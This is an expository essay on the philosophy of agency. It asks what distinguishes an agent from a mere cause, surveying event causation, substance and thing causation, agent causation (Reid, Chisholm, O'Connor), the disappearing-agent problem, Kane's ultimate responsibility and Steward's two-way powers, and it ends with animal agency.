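# What makes something an agent and not merely a cause: agents as sources of events, and whether artificial systems qualify

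## If acids and stones cause things too, why are they not agents?

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. Both words have a wide and a narrow sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, agency in the wide sense is "virtually everywhere", because any two things that change each other can count as acting on each other. In this sense, acid acts on zinc and a falling stone acts on the greenhouse roof. In the narrow sense, which most philosophers of action have used since the 1960s, only a being that can act intentionally is an agent, so acid and stones are not.

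The narrow use needs some defence. A boy who throws a stone through a window causes the window to break, and so does the stone. If the boy is an agent and the stone is not, he must differ from it in some way other than having caused the break. One family of accounts holds that an agent is a source of events. On these accounts, something starts with the boy, whereas the stone does only what an earlier event causes it to do. Whether that is right depends partly on what stones, acids and people are doing when they cause things, and philosophers disagree about this.

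### Events, things and powers

Suppose someone drops a spoonful of salt into a glass of water and the salt dissolves. One can say that the dropping caused the dissolving. Both are events, and philosophers call the relation between them event causation. One can also say that the water dissolved the salt, but water is a thing, not an event. Pasnau, in *Who killed the causality of things?*, gives a rough test for telling them apart, which is that a thing exists whole at every moment of its existence, while an event unfolds through time. The water was all there before the salt went in, whereas the dissolving had an early part and a late part.

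In philosophy, a substance is a thing that persists through change and has powers. Stones, portions of acid, dogs and people are all substances. Substance causation is causation by a substance, and its defenders hold that it does not reduce to causation by events. Agent causation is causation by an agent, and most philosophers who believe in both treat it as a special case of substance causation.

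A power is a capacity to do or undergo something. The water had the power to dissolve salt all morning, even while nothing was happening in the glass, and the salt had a matching power to be dissolved. Dropping the salt in was the trigger, the event that set off these powers. The salt dissolves only if both powers and the trigger are present. Sand dropped into the same glass does not dissolve because it lacks the matching power, and salt dropped into cooking oil does not dissolve because the oil lacks the power to dissolve it.

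Aristotle distinguished active powers to change something else from passive powers to be changed. When water dissolves salt, on this view, the water is the agent and the salt is the "patient", the thing changed. Some recent philosophers of powers reject this distinction. John Heil holds that water and salt work together and that neither has the leading part, and Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum make the same point about sugar in a liquid. *In Defense of the Agent and Patient Distinction* answers them with chemistry. A water molecule is slightly negative at its oxygen end and slightly positive at its hydrogen ends. Salt consists of positive sodium ions and negative chloride ions, held together by their opposite charges. The oxygen ends of the surrounding water molecules pull on the sodium and the hydrogen ends pull on the chloride, which separates the ions. Although the pull is mutual,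 the water molecules survive intact and the salt does not. The paper proposes a sufficient condition for being the agent in an interaction: keeping one's kind, structure and powers while the other party loses its own.

The paper admits that the asymmetry disappears if everything molecules do reduces to what subatomic particles do, because at that level the particles pull on one another equally and all of them survive. The defence therefore depends on the claim that molecules have powers that their parts lack. Even if it succeeds, "agent" names a role that a thing can have in one interaction and lose in the next. *Action, passion, power* (Oderberg, 2024) points out that water breaks up a salt crystal, but an electric current breaks up water. The enzyme sucrase, which splits table sugar in seconds where plain water would take years, is as much an agent in this sense as any person. The distinction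 between agent and patient may well be real, but it does not separate the water that dissolved the salt from the person who dropped it in.

### What the causal theory of action says

The most widely held account of that difference is the causal theory of action, which grew out of the American philosopher Donald Davidson's work in the 1960s and does not rely on powers. On this theory, an action is a bodily movement that the agent's mental states and events cause in the right way. Suppose a cook wants to salt the pasta water and believes that the tin in her hand contains salt. Her desire and belief make tipping the tin reasonable from her point of view, and they also cause her hand to tip it, so the movement is an action. If her hand tips because of a muscle spasm or because somebody bumps her elbow, the movement is a mere happening, even if her hand follows exactly the same path.

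The theory also covers unintentional actions. If the tin turns out to hold sugar, the cook has sweetened the water without meaning to. Davidson holds that she performed one action, which was intentional under the description "tipping the tin" but not under "sweetening the water". He counts it as her action because it was intentional under at least one description.

TheEXPLICIT condition "in the right way" is needed because a desire and a belief can cause a movement that is not an action. Suppose the cook decides to ruin a rival's soup with salt, and the decision unnerves her so much that her hand shakes and the salt falls in. Her desire and belief caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, but she did not salt the soup, because the shaking was something that happened to her. Philosophers call cases like this deviant causal chains, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes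 them as the most serious problem the theory has faced.

A causal theorist would say that acid is not an agent because it has no desires, beliefs or intentions, so nothing it does can have the causes that action requires. On this view, the difference lies in the kind of event that comes earlier in the causal chain, and the cook herself has no causal role beyond those events. Some critics object that this leaves the agent out. The requirement may also be too strict, since simple animals seem to act, and it is doubtful that all of them have states that represent the world as beliefs do. Defenders can reply that the theory describes only intentional agency and leaves room for simpler kinds, but they then need another explanation of why acid is not an agent of one of those kinds.

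The theory fits a wider view that all causes are events. That view is now so standard that it can look like common sense, but it is fairly new. Aristotle's followers mostly took causes to be things, and Pasnau finds that David Hume, whom many blame for the change, still wrote of "objects" as causes about as often as he wrote of events. Pasnau traces the change to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who believed that only beings with minds truly cause anything. In Reid's view, a body only passes on motion it received from elsewhere. So that physicists would still have something to study, Reid allowed them to speak of "physical causes", meaning only that events of one sort regularly follow events of another. Later philosophers mostly set aside his special causation by minds and kept the regular sequences of events.

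On Reid's view, acids and stones are not agents because, strictly, they are not causes. In the 1960s the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived a version of this view, in which causation is by events in inanimate nature and by the agent in free human action. If stones and acids cause things in the same sense that people do, Reid's answer fails.

### The case that things do all the causing

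The British metaphysician E. J. Lowe argued that acids and stones do cause things. He held that substances are the primary causes in every case, and that causation by an agent is one kind of causation by a substance. Anyone who takes powers seriously has a reason to agree, since powers belong to things rather than to events. When someone drops salt into water, the water has the power to dissolve the salt, and the dropping only brings the two into contact. Lowe's claim that substances are the primary causes has opponents, including Wong (2021) in *Agent Causation Is Not Prior to Event Causation*.

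Baron-Schmitt's *Thing Causation* gives the most careful recent argument that causation by things is fundamental. His "things" are a wider class than substances, including earlobes, belt buckles and perhaps even shadows. He leaves open whether powers are basic features of the world, so a Humean could accept his account. On that account, causation consists in a thing causing a thing to do something. Its simplest form is "A causes B to do β by doing α", where A and B are things and α and β are things they do. For example, the water (A) causes the salt (B) to dissolve (β) by pulling on its ions (α). He suspects that there is always some "by doing α" to add, but does not claim to have proved it. Causation of this form relates four items and allows chains of causes. The salt, by dissolving, causes the water to taste salty.

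The account treats events as cases of a thing doing something. A concert is a case of people performing music for an audience, and a rockslide is a case of rocks sliding. Event C then causes event E if and only if there are things A and B, and things they do, α and β, such that C is A's one and only doing of α, E is B's one and only doing of β, and A causes B to do β by doing α. The words "one and only" fix a problem in an earlier definition of Lowe's. Suppose a man waves to his neighbour with both hands, but a fence hides his left hand from her, and she waves back. He caused her to wave by waving, and his left-handed wave was a wave, so without those words the definition would wrongly count the left-handed wave as a cause of hers.

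If causation by things could also be defined in terms of causation by events, neither kind would have a claim to come first. Baron-Schmitt argues that it can't be, using a story set in a temple where roughhousing is forbidden. His friend Quinn shoves him hard, and he falls over. The shove is both forceful and sacrilegious, but only its forcefulness has anything to do with the fall. Since there is only one shove, the event that causes the fall is a sacrilegious shove. Anyone who defines what Quinn causes in terms of what events cause must then conclude that Quinn causes the fall by shoving sacrilegiously, which is false. Treating Quinn himself as the cause avoids this problem, because we can then say that he causes his friend to fall by shoving him forcefully, and not by shoving him sacrilegiously.

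An event theorist's simplest response is to grant that the water dissolved the salt but deny that this is anything more than causation by events. On this view, for a thing to cause an effect is just for it to be involved, in the right way, in an event that causes the effect. This also explains why we can say both that a bomb destroyed a building and that the explosion did. The response often relies on a picture that Gasser's *Agent-causation and Its Place in Nature* describes as Humean. In this picture, the world contains basic entities, such as events, and relations between them, and a relation is causal when events of one kind regularly follow events of another kind nearby in space and time. Salt regularly disappears after it is put in water, and the water's "power" to dissolve it adds nothing to that pattern.

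In 1934 the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad gave the event theorist another argument, based on timing. The water stood in the glass all morning, and the salt dissolved at noon. Because the water was there the whole time, it cannot by itself settle why the salt dissolved at noon, whereas an event at noon can. Baron-Schmitt replies that this holds things to a stricter standard than events. Even on Davidson's own theory, an event does not fix the time of its effect by itself; a truth about the event does, together with a law of nature. The truth that the water began pulling on the salt at noon can do the same. I think this reply works only if things always cause by doing something at a particular time, which will matter when the thing is a free agent.

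In the temple case, Davidson would say that there is one shove and one fall, and that the difference between "forcefully" and "sacrilegiously" belongs to explanation, not causation. Baron-Schmitt objects that much ordinary causal talk would then not be about causation. *Doing* (Baron-Schmitt 2020) describes Jaegwon Kim's alternative, on which each event corresponds to exactly one combination of a thing, a property and a time. Quinn's shoving forcefully and his shoving sacrilegiously are then two events, and only one of them causes the fall. This conflicts with the way people talk. If a priest gasps at the sacrilege, people will say that the same shove caused the gasp and the fall.

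These considerations about language do not seem decisive. They show that ordinary speakers draw finer causal distinctions than the events they recognize can capture, which is some reason to distrust Kim's events as an account of what people call shoves and falls. They are weaker evidence about what causes things in the world, since Kim could say that his events existed all along but lacked convenient names. Paul Humphreys argued for a third view, that whenever a substance seems to produce an effect, the real cause is some aspect or property of it (the charges on the water molecules, say, rather than the water). Steward (2011), in *Agency, Properties and Causation*, rejects the assumption that an account in terms of properties is always fuller and more accurate.

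This dispute matters less to the question about agents than it might seem, because the water and the cook are causes in the same sense on either view. If Lowe and Baron-Schmitt are right, both are causes in the primary sense. On the event theorist's view, both are causes in a derivative sense, because each is involved in an event that does the causing.

### Inanimate agents

In *Agents and their Actions*, Alvarez and Hyman (1998) accept this result and conclude that the water is an agent, a conclusion many philosophers resist. They propose that an agent is something or someone that makes things happen, and that to act is to exercise a power to cause an event. People say that beavers build dams and that oxygen rusts iron, and they speak of cleaning agents. On this view, intentional agency is one kind of agency among others.

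Much of their paper concerns what an agent causes. According to the traditional doctrine of agent causation, from Reid to Chisholm and Richard Taylor, agents cause their actions. But suppose the cook's action is an event that she causes. If her causing of it is also an action, she must cause that too, and cause the causing of it, and so on, so that tipping a tin would involve infinitely many actions. If her causing of it is not an action, the traditional theorist must explain why some causings are actions and others are not, and Alvarez and Hyman find no principle that explains this.

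They avoid the problem by denying that agents cause their actions and that actions are events. An action is a causing of an event, and that event is the action's result. English obscures this distinction because many verbs can be either transitive or intransitive. "The water dissolved the salt" describes the action, while "The salt dissolved" describes the result. "The dissolving of the salt" could mean either, just as "a movement of her hand" could mean her moving it or its moving. An argument that switches from one meaning to the other will seem to prove that she causes her own action. The result's effects, such as the water's tasting salty, are the action's consequences.

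Davidson resisted this by arguing that "the man caused his victim's death" is short for saying that something the man did, such as putting poison in the grapefruit, caused it. Alvarez and Hyman ask why "his act caused the death" should not instead be short for "he killed the victim by doing something". Even if Davidson is right, a sentence about the man's act describes one event causing another only if acts are events, which was the point in dispute.

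They also don't think that causing by agents competes with causing by events. When someone raises an arm, both the person and events in the nervous system cause the arm to rise. The neural events explain how the person can raise it, much as the pull of charges on ions explains how water can dissolve salt.

Taylor argued that inanimate things such as acid are not agents, because nobody can sensibly say that dissolving a piece of zinc is "up to" the acid. Alvarez and Hyman accept that it is not up to the acid, but they think this shows only that the acid cannot choose whether to use its power. A thing can exercise a power without having any choice about it. Taylor also thought that matter is always passive, since something else always sets it off. Alvarez and Hyman reply that nothing in nature is purely active or purely passive. A boxer, for example, is active in throwing a punch and passive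 in taking one. Everything acts by its own nature and powers and also under the pressure of its circumstances. Matter also seems much less inert when one thinks of radium or the sun rather than sticks and stones.

This dispute is partly about the word "agent". Someone can reserve it for creatures with intentions and call the acid a cause that exercises a power. But the argument still removes one popular reason for this narrow use, which is that inanimate things do not really do anything and only have things happen to them.

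### What causing leaves unexplained

Since every substance causes things, causing things cannot be what distinguishes people and animals from the rest of nature. This is awkward for those believers in agent causation who hoped it would be enough to distinguish them. Ned Markosian, for instance, has proposed that an action is free if and only if its agent causes it. Baron-Schmitt points out that someone who trips, falls on a bystander and knocks the bystander over has caused the bystander's fall just as much as a wrestler would have, but not freely or intentionally. He recommends that such theorists treat causation by the agent as necessary but not sufficient for free action, and look for what else free action requires.

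His own suggestion, in *Doing*, is that they need basic causing, which the agent does not do by doing anything further. Water does not seem to qualify, because it dissolves salt by pulling on ions. Chisholm's free agent would have to qualify, because Chisholm wanted some of the agent's effects to have no event among their causes, and when an agent causes something by doing something else, that doing is an event among the causes. It is hard to tell whether real people ever cause anything in this basic way. They raise their arms by contracting their muscles, but it is unclear whether they contract their muscles by doing something further. Alvarez and Hyman doubt that a person causes the brain events that make the muscles contract, and think that parts of the body cause them instead. Baron-Schmitt says that he is uncertain.

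Alvarez and Hyman argue instead that the cook can choose whether to exercise her power, and can choose for a reason, while the water cannot help dissolving the salt once it is in. Other philosophers base a whole account of agency on a power that its owner can use or not use. These proposals all concern how the causing starts. The water needed someone to drop the salt in. If the cook needed no such trigger, then something began with her that did not begin with the water. But if a craving or a recipe triggered her action in just the way that the salt triggered the water's, it is not yet clear what she has that the water lacks.

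## What does it mean to be the source of an event?

Given Broad's argument about timing, an explanation of why the salt in the glass dissolved at noon has to mention both the water and the fact that somebody dropped the salt in. The dropping had causes too, and so did those causes. Daniel von Wachter's *Free Agents as Cause* (2003) gives an example without people, a tidal wave that follows an undersea earthquake. Both are stages of a physical process that was under way long before the earthquake, as strain built up in the rock.

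Suppose a woman on a park bench stands up because it has started to rain and she dislikes getting wet. Philosophers who regard agents as sources (source theorists, for short) mostly deny that the rain made her stand up in the way that dropping salt in water makes it dissolve. The salt had to dissolve once it was in the water, but the woman could still have opened an umbrella or stayed where she was and got wet. Source theorists say that the rain and her dislike of it explain why standing up was sensible, but that she herself is responsible for the fact that she did it, and this part of the explanation stops with her. A causal theorist would trace this part back further, saying that her dislike of getting wet and her belief that there was shelter nearby caused her to stand, and that those states have causes in her upbringing and in the layout of the park.

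Von Wachter describes the source theorist's picture in the same terms as the tidal wave. If somebody freely raises an arm, one can trace the movement back through the muscles and nerves to a first stage. Part of that stage is what he calls a choice event, which nothing earlier caused and which occurs because the agent chooses. He argues that free actions would have to begin with choice events, but not that any such events exist.

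### Aristotle's stick, hand and man

Bianchi (2024) points out in *La causalité agentive (A)* that the idea of an agent as a source of change goes back at least to Aristotle. In *Physics*, Aristotle describes a man who moves a stone with a stick. The stick moves the stone, the hand moves the stick, and the man moves the hand. Both the stick and the man move the stone, but Aristotle holds that the man does so more strictly, because the stick can't move anything without him, whereas he could manage without the stick. He adds that a series of movers can't go back forever, since an infinite series has no first member. This argument assumes that there has to be a first member, so it won't persuade someone who believes in an endless chain of causes. The example still makes the argument attractive, because the stick has no motion of its own and can only pass on the hand's.

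Aristotle did not think the man starts the motion out of nothing. He held that nothing can move itself in the strict sense, because it would then cause and undergo the same change at once, like a teacher learning the lesson he is teaching. When an animal moves itself, one part moves another, and the whole animal counts as moving itself because it contains both parts.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s De Motu Animalium* (2025), Aristotle filled in this outline in a short treatise on how animals move. When a dog sees a piece of meat, the seeing is an activity of its soul, by which Aristotle means its body's basic living functions, such as perceiving and keeping itself alive. The seeing arouses desire, which is partly a warming of the body, and the warmth produces the forces that move the legs. The soul starts all this without itself moving, much as one side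 of a hinge stays still while the other turns. Strictly speaking, the first mover is the dog's awareness of the meat rather than the meat.

But the meat had to be there for the dog to see it. Elsewhere in the *Physics*, Aristotle says that the movement of animals is "not strictly originated by them". He reasons that they sleep while they digest, then wake and move about when the nourishment has spread through the body, so their movement begins with food from outside. The dog's movement therefore has outside causes, as the stick's does, but in the dog a perception and a desire come between those causes and the movement.

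### Three things that "source" can mean

There are at least three claims that one might be making when one calls something the source of an event:

- The event starts inside the thing, which is to say that nothing outside sets it off at the time. The thing is then an inner source.
- The thing as a whole starts the event. Its contribution is more than the contributions of its parts or of the events going on inside it.
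- Nothing earlier and outside the thing's control fully accounts for its starting the event. The thing is then an ultimate source.

The claim about where the event starts is true of a wound-up clock. Suppose someone winds a striking clock in the evening, and it strikes twelve at noon the next day. Nobody touches it at noon, and nothing in the room sets it off. The spring turns the wheels, a wheel lifts a lever, and the lever lets the hammer fall. The striking starts inside the clock, yet hardly anyone would say that the clock acts in the way the woman on the bench does. The clock as a whole contributes nothing beyond what the spring, the wheels and the hammer do, and the hammer falls at noon because of the winding and the way the clockmaker cut the wheels.

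The clock is the inner source of its striking only if we start looking after it was wound. If we go back to the previous evening, the striking began when somebody turned the key. Whether an event starts inside a thing depends partly on how far back we look, and people who say that an animal "starts" its own movements rarely say how far back they are looking.

Aristotle discusses a similar problem about stones and fire. He argues that they don't move themselves, even though a stone falls and fire rises without anything pushing them. In his view, each contains a source of being moved, not a source of moving anything. It is moved by whatever made it heavy or light, or by whatever removes an obstacle, as when someone pulls away the pillar holding up a roof. The clock's maker and winder have much the same roles. Aristotle also offers a test for self-movement. If a thing can make itself walk, it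 can also make itself not walk, so if fire moved itself upward, it should also be able to move itself downward. The clock fails this test because it can't refrain from striking.

Being an ultimate source does not guarantee agency either. A radium atom can sit unchanged for centuries and then decay. The decay starts inside the atom, and on the standard reading of quantum mechanics, no earlier event determines when it happens. But it is no more an action than the striking of the clock. Anyone who thinks that agents are ultimate sources therefore has to explain how actions differ from chance events.

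Aristotle holds that a whole animal moves itself, but only because one part of it moves another. Having an inner source of movement is not enough, since a falling stone has one and does not move itself. He allows that something earlier may account for the animal's movement. Later writers who adopted his example required much more of a self-mover.

### Reid and Chisholm on beginning something

Thomas Reid called the capacity to begin a change "active power". In his view, an agent has power over what he wills, as well as power to do it. Reid also believed that only beings with minds truly cause anything, and that every change has a true cause. Bianchi points out that these two beliefs together imply that humans, angels or God must bring about every change in the universe, so for Reid the source of a tidal wave is some being with a will rather than the earthquake.

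Reid required more of a source than that the event start inside it, as his remark about Cato, the Roman statesman famous for his integrity, shows. An ancient author had written that Cato was good because he could not be otherwise. Reid objected that, taken literally, this praises Cato's constitution, "which was no more the work of Cato than his existence". Goodness that simply followed from Cato's constitution would have started inside him, but Reid would have given him credit only if he had been able to act badly and had acted well instead.

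Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, quotes this remark and builds an argument on the same thought. He considers a man who shoots another. If the man is responsible, it was in his power to fire and also in his power not to. He would have lacked this power if somebody had forced his finger onto the trigger or hypnotized him. Chisholm holds that he would also have lacked it if his own beliefs and desires had caused him to fire, because he could then have done nothing else, just as a badly built dam has to break when the flood comes. But if nothing caused the shot, nobody was responsible for it. Chisholm concludes that if the man is responsible, he himself must have caused some event involved in the shooting, and no other event caused it.

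Chisholm borrows two medieval terms, calling causation by events transeunt and causation by agents immanent. In Aristotle's example, a man moves a stone with a staff. Events in the man's brain and muscles cause his hand to move, the motion of the hand causes the motion of the staff, and the motion of the staff causes the motion of the stone, all by transeunt causation. But some event, presumably in the brain, has only the man as its cause. Chisholm says that "each of us, when we act, is a prime mover unmoved", a role that some would reserve for God.

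The argument's most disputed step is the one about beliefs and desires. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, and compatibilists hold that people can act freely even if it is true. G. E. Moore had suggested that "he could have done otherwise" means only that he would have done otherwise if he had chosen to. That could be true of the gunman even if his beliefs and desires caused the shot. Chisholm answers that something similar is true of the dam, which would have held if there had been no flood. If the man couldn't have chosen differently, the fact that a different choice would have had a different result doesn't show that he could have done otherwise. This is a good objection to Moore's analysis, but it doesn't show that the analyses compatibilists have proposed since then all fail.

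One objection Chisholm considers to his own view is that a man who moves his hand does nothing to his brain, and may not even know that he has one. Chisholm replies that people make many things happen that they don't "do", if doing something requires knowing what you are doing. Someone who picks up a staff also moves air particles and frees blades of grass from its weight. He may make a brain event happen in the same way, although the brain event comes before the staff moves instead of after.

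The other objection is harder to answer. If the man undergoes no change when he causes the brain event, it is unclear what distinguishes his causing it from its just happening. Chisholm can say only that in one case the man caused it and in the other he did not. He adds that causation by events is no clearer, since nobody can explain what it is for one event to cause another except by saying that it does. Reid had even suggested that people get the idea of a cause from experiencing their own power to produce effects. But the two kinds of causation do not seem equally unclear. To test whether a spark causes an explosion, one can look for otherwise similar occasions without a spark and see whether anything explodes. The man is there whether or not the brain event occurs, so this kind of comparison can't show what he contributes.

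Reid and Chisholm both require the agent to be an ultimate source of the event, and both require the agent as a whole to start it. Chisholm expressly denies that the man's beliefs and desires can start it for him. Neither view depends on the claim that stones and acids are not causes. Someone who thinks that water, the substance, dissolves salt can still say that water needs a trigger and that the woman on the bench does not.

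Timothy O'Connor took a milder position in *Agent causation* (1995). He prefers to call people "not wholly moved movers" rather than unmoved ones, and he treats causation by agents and causation by events as two kinds of one basic notion, the production of an effect. "Not wholly" matters because it seems obvious that the rain and the woman's dislike of getting wet had some influence on her. O'Connor also argues that agent causation is compatible with explaining actions by reasons. The encyclopedia article *Agent Causation* likewise notes that some believers in agent causation say that no earlier event caused what the agent caused, while others say only that no earlier events were sufficient for it. The more cautious version still makes the agent an ultimate source, because the earlier events do not fully account for the action.

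Chisholm later changed his 1964 position. Von Wachter reports that by the late 1970s Chisholm thought agents cause things in unfree actions too, and took the question to be whether "Jones killed his uncle" could be translated into statements that mention only events as causes. Von Wachter objects that we cannot learn how the killing came about from whether the sentence can be translated. If a machine wired to somebody's brain makes him try to raise his arm, "he raised his arm" may still be untranslatable, even though no special kind of causation was involved. This seems right, and it means that the agent as a whole can count as a cause in a sense too weak to support the claim that anything begins with the agent.

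Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann also give an action an ultimate beginning, but without making the whole agent its cause. On their view, an action begins with an act of will, or volition, that has no cause. The woman stands up because she wills to, and her willing is by its nature something she does, though neither she nor anything else causes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that this makes her merely the person in whom the volition occurs and leaves her control over it unexplained.

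### The disappearing agent

So far the case for sources has rested on freedom and responsibility. Some critics think that the causal theory of action goes wrong earlier, because on that theory nobody does anything. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent. In outline, the argument runs:

1. On the causal theory, an action consists of events and states in a person (desires, beliefs, intentions) causing a movement of the body.
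2. When someone acts, that person brings something about.
3. Events and states in a person can cause a movement without the person's bringing anything about.
4. Nothing in the causal theory turns the one into the other.
5. So the causal theory leaves out the agent, and with the agent, what makes the movement an action.

The causal theorist accepts that people bring things about and that some inner causes don't amount to action, as when the cook's nerves shake the salt into her rival's soup. She disputes the fourth step. On her view, the agent acts *through* her mental states, so for the woman to stand up just is for her desire and belief, or her intention, to cause her rising in the right way. Water still dissolves salt even though it does so by the pull of its molecules, and it is not obvious why the woman should disappear as the agent when someone explains how she stands up.

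David Velleman made the argument famous in 1992. He imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him, his replies become sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realizes that old grievances had produced in him an intention to end the friendship, and that this intention had made his replies sharper. His desires, beliefs and intention caused his behavior in the way the causal theory requires, but he feels that he took no part in it. Velleman concludes that the theory describes defective actions but misses the fullest kind of human action. To fill the gap, he looks for a mental state that the agent can't disown, rather than bringing in irreducible causation by the agent. He proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. In his view, the agent takes part in an action when this desire adds its force to the other motives for it.

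Alfred Mele, who defends the causal theory, thinks a desire cannot play the role of an agent, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do not. He also denies that the agent is missing from Velleman's quarrel with his friend. Velleman ended the friendship, though halfheartedly and without realizing what he was doing, so Mele suggests that the problem is one of a shrinking agent. Markus Schlosser adds that it is implausible to divide actions into those in which the agent takes part and those in which the agent does not. I think these replies answer Velleman's example, because a person who snaps at a friend does something even if he does not know why.

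Jennifer Hornsby's version is more radical because she thinks the causal theory fails for every action, including the simplest. In her view, adding another mental state, as Velleman does, only adds another item inside the person and still leaves out the person's doing anything. She needs the agent as a whole to have a causal role that the states and events in the agent do not take over. Mele's reply does not settle the matter for her because it assumes that such states and events can add up to somebody's acting, which she denies. The comparison with water helps the causal theorist only if people relate to their desires in something like the way water relates to its molecules. Causal theorists have not agreed on what "the right way" is, which helps Hornsby. If they could say what distinguishes the cook's deliberate tipping of the tin from her nervous shaking without mentioning the agent again,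 there would be much less reason to think that they had left the agent out.

Derk Pereboom instead uses the argument against the view that mental events cause free decisions but leave their outcome open. Suppose that a woman's moral reasons favour keeping a promise, her self-interest favours breaking it, and the two motives are equally strong. The events leading up to her decision give each outcome a chance of about one half, and she keeps the promise. On this view, only those earlier events had any causal role, and they did not settle the outcome, so nothing about her settled it. Her decision seems like the decay of the radium atom. An agent who was a cause in her own right could have settled the outcome, although Pereboom doubts that such agents exist.

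Joana Rigato, in *Reductionism, Agency and Free Will* (2015), considers the answer that the woman may identify with the motive that prevails, so that it is as though she had caused the decision herself. Rigato objects that such identification isn't distinctive of free agency. Her objection seems fair, since someone whose motives determined her decision could identify with them just as strongly, and identifying with a motive afterwards doesn't explain why it prevailed. But Pereboom's argument applies to fewer views than Hornsby's. It doesn't threaten a causal theorist who thinks the woman's mental states did determine the outcome, unless Pereboom can also show that an agent must be an ultimate source.

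### Kane's ultimate responsibility

Robert Kane made the most demanding version of that claim. Chisholm had touched on it in 1964, when he allowed that a man might be responsible for what his desires made him do if he was also responsible for having those desires. Kane generalized this in *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), arguing that an agent is ultimately responsible for an action only if she is responsible for anything that is a sufficient reason, cause or motive for it. Suppose an official turns down a bribe because her character made her unable to take it. She is ultimately responsible for refusing only if things she did earlier make her at least partly responsible for having that character.

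Those earlier actions may have had sufficient causes too, and then the same condition applies to them. To stop this regress, Kane holds that some of a person's actions had no sufficient cause or motive, and that the person could have done otherwise. He calls these self-forming actions, and they need not be common. The official may refuse the bribe without hesitation, and Kane would still count the refusal as her own if she had made herself honest by struggling with such temptations in the past. Here Kane asks for less than Reid, who would not praise Cato unless Cato could have acted badly. But Kane also requires, as Reid does not, that the agent helped form the character and motives from which she acts, even when nothing earlier fixes what she does now.

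Kane's example of a self-forming action is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She wants to stop and help, but she also wants to get to the meeting for the sake of her career. Kane suggests that two processes in her brain compete, each making the other's outcome uncertain. Whichever wins, she will have succeeded in something she was trying to do and had reasons for doing. Kane hopes this distinguishes her choice from mere chance. Pereboom would say that nothing about her determined which of her two efforts succeeded.

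Kane does not believe in irreducible causation by agents. The businesswoman's efforts and motives do all the causing, and apart from the uncertainty of the outcome, a causal theorist could accept his description of what goes on in her. Kane wants a person's choices not to follow wholly from a past she had no part in making. Hornsby's complaint would stand even if nothing in anyone's brain were ever uncertain, because she wants the person herself to make the choices.

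## Do agents have a kind of power that inanimate things lack?

The British philosopher Helen Steward agrees with Hornsby about this and gives the most developed account of what it requires of the person. She counts water and stones as causes too, so she distinguishes agents by a kind of power that people and many other animals have and water lacks.

### Powers that must act and powers that need not

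Water has the power to dissolve copper sulphate, and it must do so when the two are put together under the right conditions. This is a one-way power, which its owner must exercise once all the conditions for doing so are in place. Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, contrasts it with a two-way power, which its owner can exercise or not exercise at a given moment, with everything that came before held fixed. The woman on the park bench has such a power if, when the rain starts, nothing about the weather, her dislike of getting wet or the state of her brain makes it certain that she will stand up or that she won't.

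Steward differs from most compatibilists because she thinks an agent could have acted otherwise with everything that came before held fixed. A compatibilist in Moore's style can say that the woman could have stayed on the bench, meaning that she would have stayed if she had minded the rain less. Steward means that she could have stayed even if the rain and her dislike of it were exactly the same.

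Steward also notes that, at noon, the woman seems to have both the power to stand at noon and the power to sit at noon. If both were one-way powers, and all the conditions for both were in place, she would have to stand and sit at once. Since that is impossible, Steward concludes that she can leave these powers unused. A compatibilist can deny that the conditions for both are ever in place together. Perhaps staying on the bench required a weaker dislike of rain than the woman had at noon. The argument will therefore convince only those who already believe that she could have done either, just as she was.

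### Settling

Steward's main argument for two-way powers depends on what she calls settling. To settle a matter is to make it the case, by acting, that something left open until then goes one way. Whether the woman will be on her feet at noon is open until she stands up or lets the moment pass. Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. When an agent acts, something is up to that agent.
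2. For something to be up to an agent when she acts, she must settle it then.
3. Nobody can settle what something earlier has already settled.
4. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature settled everything long ago.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody ever acts.

The argument does not rely on the idea that things, rather than events, are causes. Steward and Clarke agree that wind could ripple the surface of a pond in a deterministic world.

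Steward concludes that agency of any kind, not only free agency, is incompatible with determinism, a view she calls Agency Incompatibilism. She thinks determinism would leave no agents to blame, because if earlier events made every movement inevitable, there would be nothing left for anyone to do. In *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility* (2012), she contrasts this with the usual reason for thinking that determinism threatens responsibility, which is that it would be unfair to blame people for what they could not avoid.

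Steward's claim that agency requires indeterminism seems to make the existence of agents depend on physics. If physicists proved determinism, that would mean nobody had ever acted, even to scratch an itch, which is absurd. Steward replies that physics alone could not prove determinism, because determinism is a claim about every fact, including facts about stock market crashes. Nobody can derive all of those facts from the laws of physics without assuming that the physical facts fix everything else, and she rejects this metaphysical assumption. She admits that a discovery might still prove her wrong, and says she would then have to withdraw her claim that agency requires indeterminism.

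For Steward, an agent can settle something without making a decision. People pace up and down, jiggle their feet and scratch their heads without thinking about it. Causal theorists have to find a desire and a belief behind each of these movements or deny that they are actions. Steward finds both options implausible. On her view, a man who absent-mindedly jiggles his foot settles where it goes by moving it, and the movement is up to him in the weak sense that he can move his foot or not.

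### Cats and spiders

Because settling needs no deliberation, Steward sees no reason to restrict it to human beings. She counts cows, spiders and perhaps earthworms as agents. She thinks this makes her view easier to reconcile with biology than most kinds of incompatibilism. Claiming that human beings are the only large objects whose behaviour the past does not fix would look like special pleading for one species. She finds it more likely that two-way powers evolved in simpler animals long before anyone could reflect on reasons.

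Steward holds that a piece of behaviour is an action only if, under some description, the agent was able not to do it. The agent need not have been able to avoid it under every description. This is how she deals with the apparent problem of instinct. She accepts that a bored cat that has just spotted a mouse in the grass may be unable not to stalk it, but says that the cat can still take one route or another, go faster or slower, and stop to look again or keep going. The relevant description may therefore be as detailed as "creeping round the left side of the flowerpot at that speed".

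The variety of a cat's routes does not show that they are open in Steward's sense. When a cat goes left on Monday and right on Tuesday, the smells, the light and the cat's own condition differ, and those differences may have fixed the route each time. Nobody can put a cat back in exactly the same state to see whether it sometimes goes the other way. Steward infers this openness from the claim that a cat whose past had fixed its every movement would not be doing anything, so her case for animals depends on the settling argument.

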